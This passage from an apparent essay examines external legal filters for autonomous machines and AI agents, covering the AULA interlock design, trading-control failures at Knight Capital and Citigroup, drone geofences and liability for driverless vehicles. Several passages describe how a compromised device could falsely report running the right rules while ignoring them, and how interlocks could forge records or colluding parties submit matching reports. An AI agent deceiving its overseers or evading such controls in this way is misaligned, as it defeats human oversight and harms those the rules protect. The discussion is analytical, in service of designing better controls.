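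Suppose two delivery robots meet on a ramp that is too narrow for both. Under the old rule the robot going up gives way, and under the new rule the robot going down does. Either rule works if both robots have it. But if the robot going up has the old rule and the other has the new one, both wait. If it is the other way round, both go ahead and collide.

This need not be rare. If 98% of 10,000 robots receive the update in the first hour, 200 still have the old rule. When two robots meet at random, the chance that they have different rules is

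2 × 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 4%

The town can avoid most of this by sending the new rule weeks ahead with an effective date. Robots offline on that day will still switch on time if their clocks are correct. For robots that missed the message, each set of rules can have an expiry date, after which the robot stops or does only what is lawful under both versions. An emergency ban is harder because the town cannot send it weeks ahead.

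Rules that differ by place raise a similar problem. A robot that crosses a town boundary needs the next town's rules before it arrives, since there may be no signal at the boundary. If robots from the two towns meet on the boundary, each may correctly follow its own town's law and still reach a different answer about which one gives way.

Attackers can create the same differences on purpose by tampering with devices. Loke describes an experiment in which researchers flew a drone to within 100 metres of a building, exploited a weakness in the wireless connection of its light bulbs, and made the bulbs flash "SOS". An attacker who can exploit a charger in this way could change both its policy and its filter. The charger could then report to the hub that it has the correct version of the rules while ignoring them.

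A filter outside the device is harder to bypass. If the hub can switch off the charger's power, changing the charger's software isn't enough to evade the rule. But a shared filter is also a more valuable target, because an attacker who took over its online updates could corrupt every device at once.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

The most detailed recent proposal for connected agents is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which is for AI agents that deal with agents from other organisations. Blycha, Myint and colleagues describe it in *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026). They argue that existing technical standards can show that an agent has permission to use a system, but don't identify the person it acts for or the legal authority for the act.

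AULA therefore starts with a public registry, which would hold an entry for each AI system and link it to an identified person or company, though the public could not see the name. If an agent created another agent, the new one would get its own entry and could receive no more authority than its creator has. Organisations that join would refuse to deal with unregistered agents, including unregistered copies of registered ones.

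The filter, called a "legal interlock", is a plug-in that checks each legally significant action against contracts and policies that have both ordinary wording and clauses a program can apply. These documents can also refer to the legislation and court decisions in force at the time of the action. The interlock first confirms that the agent is the registered one and then returns one of four verdicts: allow, deny, escalate to a responsible person, or forward to a server called the "control plane". It forwards an action when the decision depends on information it doesn't have locally. A learned component may make the result stricter, but it can't turn a denial into permission.

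Suppose a bank's payment agent has a limit of £25,000 and receives an instruction to pay £40,000. The interlock can check with the control plane before releasing the money. Whatever the result, the interlock sends a record containing the agent's identity, the version of the clause, the time, the result, and a digital fingerprint of the message. The message stays with the banks unless they have agreed otherwise. The record remains even if the agent existed for only thirty seconds.

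When two organisations share a contract, AULA sends both interlocks the same version of its clauses. Each interlock signs a report of the version it applied and its verdict, and software on both sides compares the reports. For most actions, the comparison happens after the action, so it would reveal that two robots had used different rules on the ramp but would not prevent the collision.

AULA looks for many joint violations only after they happen. Two payments of £20,000 might each pass the check but together break a rule about the whole transaction. If one agent made both payments, a cap on its total spending could prevent this. If agents from different companies made them, AULA would search their combined records for the pattern after the money had moved. Checking afterwards could still be useful for discriminatory insurance quotes, but it is too late to prevent a power line from being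 overloaded. The parties can also choose a privacy setting that hides the content of their messages, in which case AULA cannot detect patterns that appear only in that content.

For some actions, the contract can require several interlocks to approve in advance, as a bank may require two signatures on a large cheque. Blycha and colleagues call this a "conjunction clause". It would not solve the charger problem unless at least one interlock checked the total, because ten interlocks that each checked only the 7 kW limit would all approve. A clause that forwarded every request above 5 kW to the control plane would be simpler, but the control plane would then be doing the hub's job.

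AULA handles lost connections reasonably well. A disconnected interlock keeps using its last copy of the rules for as long as those rules allow, and then the agent's authority shrinks or ends. If somebody withdraws an agent's authority, the control plane sends the change to the agent's interlock and to the interlocks of the organisations the agent deals with. An organisation that hasn't yet received the change may still accept the agent, but the records show how long the delay lasted.

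Much of this is still a design. Blycha and colleagues have not yet published a full specification of the protocol that agents would use to prove their authority, a formal account of the verdicts, an analysis of possible attacks, or figures for the delay the interlock adds to each action. They acknowledge that an interlock could forge or suppress its own records, and that two dishonest parties could submit matching reports.

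The closest test results they cite come from a simpler filter for government advice, the Flinders Harness. Its developers, Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino, scored about 12,600 responses from four language models, and every model did better with the harness. It worked in South Australia and Victoria after a change to one configuration file. But the tests covered only single answers to users, and the developers limit their recommendations to that use. The results support putting rules outside the model but provide no evidence about agents that act on one another.

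A direct test of AULA is under way. The University of Western Australia's *Project launch* (2026) describes a plan for four months of supercomputer simulations comparing agents that use legal guardrails with agents that don't. The results will appear in a joint technical report. One of the partners, LexChip, has applied for a patent on legal enforcement inside devices, so an independent replication would be valuable.

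The university describes the comparison group as agents without legal guardrails, while Blycha and colleagues say that it uses existing controls. The difference matters because, if those agents have no filter at all, almost any runtime check could reduce harm, even an easily built spending limit. To show that the registry and the shared contracts help, the researchers would need to compare AULA with ordinary filters that enforce the same limits.

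## Filters that law already requires, and who answers when they fail

American stockbrokers have had to check automated orders against spending limits since 2011. Their record is a good test of the claim that external filters make compliance easier to audit and enforce, because regulators have published detailed accounts of what went wrong. These accounts are lopsided, though, because regulators investigate the days when a filter fails and nobody counts the bad orders that filters stop.

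### Checking orders before they reach the market

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls that reject any order that would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they seem to duplicate other orders.

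The rule lets each broker choose its own numerical limits, which must be "appropriate", and requires its controls to be "reasonably designed". The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Regulators therefore don't have to define an excessive order for every firm, but they often learn that a firm chose badly only after an accident.

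Knight Capital had such an accident on 1 August 2012. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's router took each customer's order, called a parent order, and sent it to the exchanges as one or more smaller child orders. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once the parent order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and didn't retest Power Peg.

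In July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers. The code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes. It was left about $3.5 billion long in some stocks and $3.15 billion short in others, and lost more than $460 million.

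Knight had filters, but most of them checked orders before the router received them, when nothing was wrong with the orders yet. A filter can only catch faults in the components that come before it, so it has to be the last thing an action passes through. Knight also limited the price of each order to within 9.5% of the best quote, but this limit didn't cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders.

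The missing check is simple. The SEC suggests comparing the orders that leave the router with those that enter it, which could take this form:

shares already traded + shares in open child orders + shares in the new child order ≤ shares in the parent order

If a customer orders 500 shares, the check stops the router from buying more than 500. It would work whatever had gone wrong inside the router, even if nobody knew that Power Peg existed, which is a strong practical argument for an external filter.

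A limit on Knight's total position would have worked too. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight built up $6.65 billion in positions in 2,700 seconds, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. If the positions grew evenly, a working limit would have stopped the router in about a second. Knight relied on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits and that fell behind when trading was heavy.

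From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system also sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the trouble started, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router, so in practice it had no fallback action.

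Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the loss, so it probably gave Knight little extra reason to be careful. But the rule made the case easier to bring, because the SEC only had to show that Knight lacked particular controls, which it could list, and not that anyone meant to disrupt the market.

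The case is less encouraging about audits, because it is much harder to notice the checks a filter lacks than to audit the ones it has. Knight's own staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

### When a trader can click past the filter

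At Citigroup's London trading firm, the filter detected the mistake, but the trader was able to override most of its warnings. On 2 May 2022, the trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024), the trader typed the value into the field for the number of units, which created a basket worth $444 billion.

The software had hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override, and soft blocks, which a trader could. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, says the order set off 711 alerts, 65 of them hard blocks. All the alerts appeared in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader overrode all the soft blocks, and the window didn't require anyone to read them first.

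Hard blocks in the order system stopped $248 billion of the basket. Other controls apparently stopped about $7 billion more, since the FCA reports that $255 billion was blocked in total and $189 billion went to a trading algorithm. The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, so the trader had time to notice the error and cancel after about 15 minutes. By then it had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had intended to sell.

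A hard block on the size of the whole basket would have prevented all of this. The London desk had a limit of $2 billion for each stock in a basket but none for the basket as a whole, although the equivalent desk in New York had one. The car chargers had the same problem, but here it arose inside a single firm. The two regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls.

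Soft blocks are still useful because some unusual orders are correct, and a filter that stopped them all would be expensive. But an override should require the trader to address the specific problem. One line giving the basket's value as $444 billion would probably have helped more than the 711 warnings did.

The European Union has a similar requirement. According to A&O Shearman's *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance on algorithmic pre-trade controls*, the MiFID II directive requires firms to prevent incorrect orders, and Delegated Regulation 2017/589 specifies the controls. The regulation is more specific than the American rule and requires limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages. It also requires a throttle, aimed at failures like Knight's, that switches a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person switches it back on.

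National authorities had been supervising these controls differently despite detailed rules, so the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued a briefing in February. Linklaters, a law firm, traces the briefing to a review held after Citigroup's error caused a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. The briefing also covers the use of hard and soft blocks.

In the United States, exchanges still enforce Rule 15c3-5, and they now check how brokers handle overrides. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that the exchange fined the broker $85,000, partly because the broker had no proper system until July 2025 for recording and reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks.

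### Filters that only warn

A geofence is a filter that keeps drones out of forbidden airspace. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, began adding geofences in 2013, although US law didn't require them. DJI drew the zones, and its software blocked flights in the most sensitive ones unless DJI unlocked them. Even a fire service with official permission to fly could need DJI to unlock a zone.

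A company can withdraw a voluntary filter whenever it likes. In January 2025, DJI replaced its own zones in the United States with the Federal Aviation Administration's and stopped blocking flights there. Pilots now see a warning they can dismiss. DJI argued that the law makes the pilot responsible for the flight, and that drones now broadcast an identifier that helps the authorities find offenders. The rules on the map now come from a public authority, which is an improvement, but the drone no longer enforces them.

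EU law also requires only a warning. Drones in several of its standard classes must have "geo-awareness", which alerts the pilot to a possible breach of airspace limits but doesn't have to prevent one.

The effect of DJI's change is hard to measure. The company said that a similar change in Europe a year earlier had brought no evidence of increased risk, but it has an obvious interest in saying so. Counts of drone sightings near airports are poor evidence either way, because many sightings are never confirmed and the identification rules arrived at about the same time. The counts also don't show how many pilots would have flown into a zone if DJI had never blocked them.

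Speed assistance in cars has a stronger legal basis. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 has required it in all newly registered cars since July 2024. The car works out the speed limit from road signs, a map or both, and alerts the driver when the car exceeds it. Manufacturers can use a sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back, or automatic speed control. The driver must be able to override the system by pressing the accelerator. The driver can also switch it off, but it turns back on the next time the car starts.

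The public authorities set the limit, the manufacturer builds the device, and the driver can override it. The law doesn't require the car to report an override to anyone. The driver still faces the usual fine if the police detect the speeding, so the device may encourage compliance but doesn't make enforcement easier.

The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigned for the technology, estimated that it could eventually reduce road deaths by 20%. It also criticised the law for allowing simple sound warnings, which drivers are more likely to find annoying and switch off. Measuring the system's effect reliably will take time. If new cars replace about 4% of the fleet each year, only around a tenth of cars have the system because of the 2024 deadline. Early buyers of new cars also differ from other drivers, so comparing their accidents with everyone else's wouldn't isolate the system's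 effect.

The driver can dismiss the filter, which might make it seem hardly worth having. With the delivery robot, there may be nobody on board to do so, and the law then has to specify whether the machine itself may overrule its filter.

### What the law asks of driverless vehicles

Germany has the clearest legal requirement for such a filter. Its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to be able to follow the traffic rules by itself. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a rule, it must put itself into a "minimal-risk state", which usually means stopping in a safe place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes manoeuvres to a human, called the technical supervisor, who can approve one remotely.

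When a van blocks the way, the vehicle stops, requests permission from the supervisor to drive around it, and goes if the supervisor agrees. A person who can see the situation makes the exception, so the drafters don't have to foresee it. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre ordered by the supervisor if it would endanger people.

The arrangement takes time and staff. If one supervisor looks after 50 vehicles and each needs help twice an hour, there are 100 requests an hour, or one every 36 seconds. The supervisor could easily start approving them as quickly as the Citigroup trader dismissed warnings. The vehicle also has to detect that it is about to break a rule, which is harder when the rule is vague.

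UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and requires them to comply with the traffic rules of the country where the car is driving. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations was due to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft relies heavily on a "safety case", in which the manufacturer argues, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. It also requires the manufacturer to have a system for managing safety and to monitor its vehicles after they go on sale.

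None of these laws requires an external filter. They specify a result, which a manufacturer may achieve with a filter, a well-trained policy or both. A separate filter could still make a safety case easier to write, because the manufacturer could prove some properties of the filter that it can't prove of the policy. An assessor who has read about Knight would want to know which faults could arise after the filter.

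California's newest rule applies after a violation has happened. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. Since July 2026, state law has allowed an officer to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no fine. It is useful mainly as a record, because the department also controls the company's permits and can look for repeated violations.

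Notices of violations may be more useful than fines. A $200 ticket means little to a large company, but ten notices for the same kind of U-turn would point to a fault in software that every vehicle in the fleet shares. But the notices will cover only the violations that an officer sees.

### Who answers

If the filter lets the delivery robot cross on red and the robot injures a cyclist, the shop, the robot's manufacturer, the supplier of its policy and the committee that wrote the rules can each plausibly blame someone else.

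The argument for holding the shop liable is that it chose to use the robot and profits from it. German law already makes the keeper of a motor vehicle, including a driverless one, liable for injuries without proof of fault, so the victim doesn't have to find out which component failed. The shop can fairly object that it can't inspect the filter or the policy, so making it pay does little to improve either. But the shop can buy insurance, and insurers have a reason to charge less for robots with better records.

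The manufacturer can do more to prevent the accident because it decides how the filter and the policy fit together. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 follows this reasoning. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised self-driving vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives itself. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into operation in 2027.

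The policy's supplier will say that the filter should have stopped the robot, the filter's supplier will say that the policy shouldn't have directed it to cross, and both will be right. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole. The cyclist could therefore claim from either. The companies could agree between themselves that the policy's supplier pays for every blocked attempt above a certain number. Otherwise, that supplier has little reason to reduce attempts that another company's filter usually catches.

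The committee is the hardest to hold responsible. If it is a public body, the cyclist may find it difficult to sue over the rules it drafted. The same directive gives manufacturers a defence if the defect results from complying with legal requirements. So if the state wrote a faulty rule and required every robot to use it, the manufacturer might escape liability and the cyclist might recover damages only from the shop. The 2017 proposal doesn't discuss compensation, which is a serious gap.

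The trading rule avoids the gap by making one broker responsible for the whole filter. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of it. The Code of Federal Regulations allows the broker to assign some regulatory checks by contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and is better placed to carry them out, but the first broker keeps overall responsibility. The broker may also use software from an independent company, according to the National Law Review's report on SEC staff guidance.

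Lumbreras wants almost the opposite, a module that neither users nor programmers control. Her reason is sound, because a firm that controls its own filter can weaken it. Knight ended up with a bad filter even without a motive to weaken it. But a firm can hardly answer for a filter that it isn't allowed to change. A reasonable compromise would let a public authority set minimum rules, which the firm could tighten but not loosen, and keep the firm responsible for the result.

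Zurek and colleagues report a broad consensus that commanders in war remain legally responsible however many legal tests they delegate to a device. The commander's decision moves to before the device is sent out, and it requires knowing how reliable the device is, roughly how it will behave, and how it will cope with enemy countermeasures. This standard is demanding for somebody who didn't design the device, and unfair if the manufacturer won't disclose the test results.

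Where money can repair the harm, it seems best to compensate the victim first and decide who is liable afterwards. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 takes this approach. The insurer compensates the victim of an accident caused by a self-driving car and can then claim from whoever was responsible. A log of the facts the filter received, the rules it applied and what it decided would help resolve that claim, provided that none of the companies in the dispute could edit the log.

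### Room to disobey

In *The Pros and Cons of Legal Automation and its Governance*, Ugo Pagallo and Massimo Durante, who teach legal philosophy at the University of Turin, examine what a society loses when technology applies the law automatically, even if enforcement improves. A legal rule ordinarily sets out what ought to happen and the penalty if it doesn't. Automation replaces this with technology that prevents the forbidden act.

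They worry that automatic enforcement removes the gap between a law's wording and its application, where the public learns what the law means in practice. They also worry that it shifts power from courts to the programmers who code the rule, and that the more choices technology removes, the closer the law comes to paternalism. Their reasoning supports a right to disobey, though they don't argue for one, because people can't break an unjust law in protest if their equipment prevents it.

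In August 2014, US authorities restricted the airspace over Ferguson, Missouri, during protests over a police shooting. The Associated Press later obtained recordings in which officials acknowledged that the purpose was to keep news helicopters away. A mandatory geofence would have applied the ban to every drone at once, including a journalist's, before anyone could contest it. If drones only warned their operators, the journalist could have flown, risked a penalty and challenged the ban in court.

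Pagallo and Durante also discuss a case which shows that a legal filter can itself break the law. SABAM, which manages music rights in Belgium, wanted the social network Netlog to install a filter that would check everything its users stored and block files that infringed copyright. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law doesn't allow a national court to order such a filter. It would have applied to all users, indefinitely and at Netlog's expense. The Court also said that the filter might fail to distinguish unlawful files from lawful ones, and so block lawful communication.

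In the same paper, Pagallo and Durante offer one reply, which is that constraining robots is much less objectionable than constraining people. A grocery robot has no conscience to override and no political opinions to express, and nobody loses any freedom if it waits at a red light all night. This is convincing for a robot running errands by itself, but less so as more human activity depends on machines, because blocking a machine such as the journalist's drone also constrains the person using it.

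The kind of rule a filter enforces also matters. Pagallo and Durante borrow H. L. A. Hart's distinction between plain cases, where people generally agree on how the law applies, and hard cases, where they disagree about its terms or principles. They would allow automation for plain cases and leave hard ones to people. They add that people must also decide which cases are plain, because a filter that sorted them would already be making the contested judgement. The price limit on a share order is a plain case. The flight ban over Ferguson looked like one on a map, and only the reason behind the ban made it a hard case. No filter could have detected that reason.

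That example suggests letting people override a filter when a rule restricts them directly, as long as the override is recorded. The person could then act at once and answer for it later, much as the law has always worked. For the router at Knight or a car with nobody in it, there is no protester to protect, so a hard block takes away very little. The difficult cases are overrides that endanger somebody else. A journalist may be justified in flying a drone over a protest, but a drone in the path of a rescue helicopter can kill its crew, and a geofence that receives the same coordinates from both cannot distinguish them.

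Defenders of automatic enforcement can also say that the public argument should happen earlier, when somebody writes the rule. People could object to a published code for delivery robots before any robot used it, which most people can't do with the private judgement of a driver or a police officer. Arguing over the rule in advance would work well for the town's ramps and crossings, but it would not have worked for Knight's or Citigroup's limits, which the firms chose themselves, or for DJI's old map, which the company could redraw without asking anyone.
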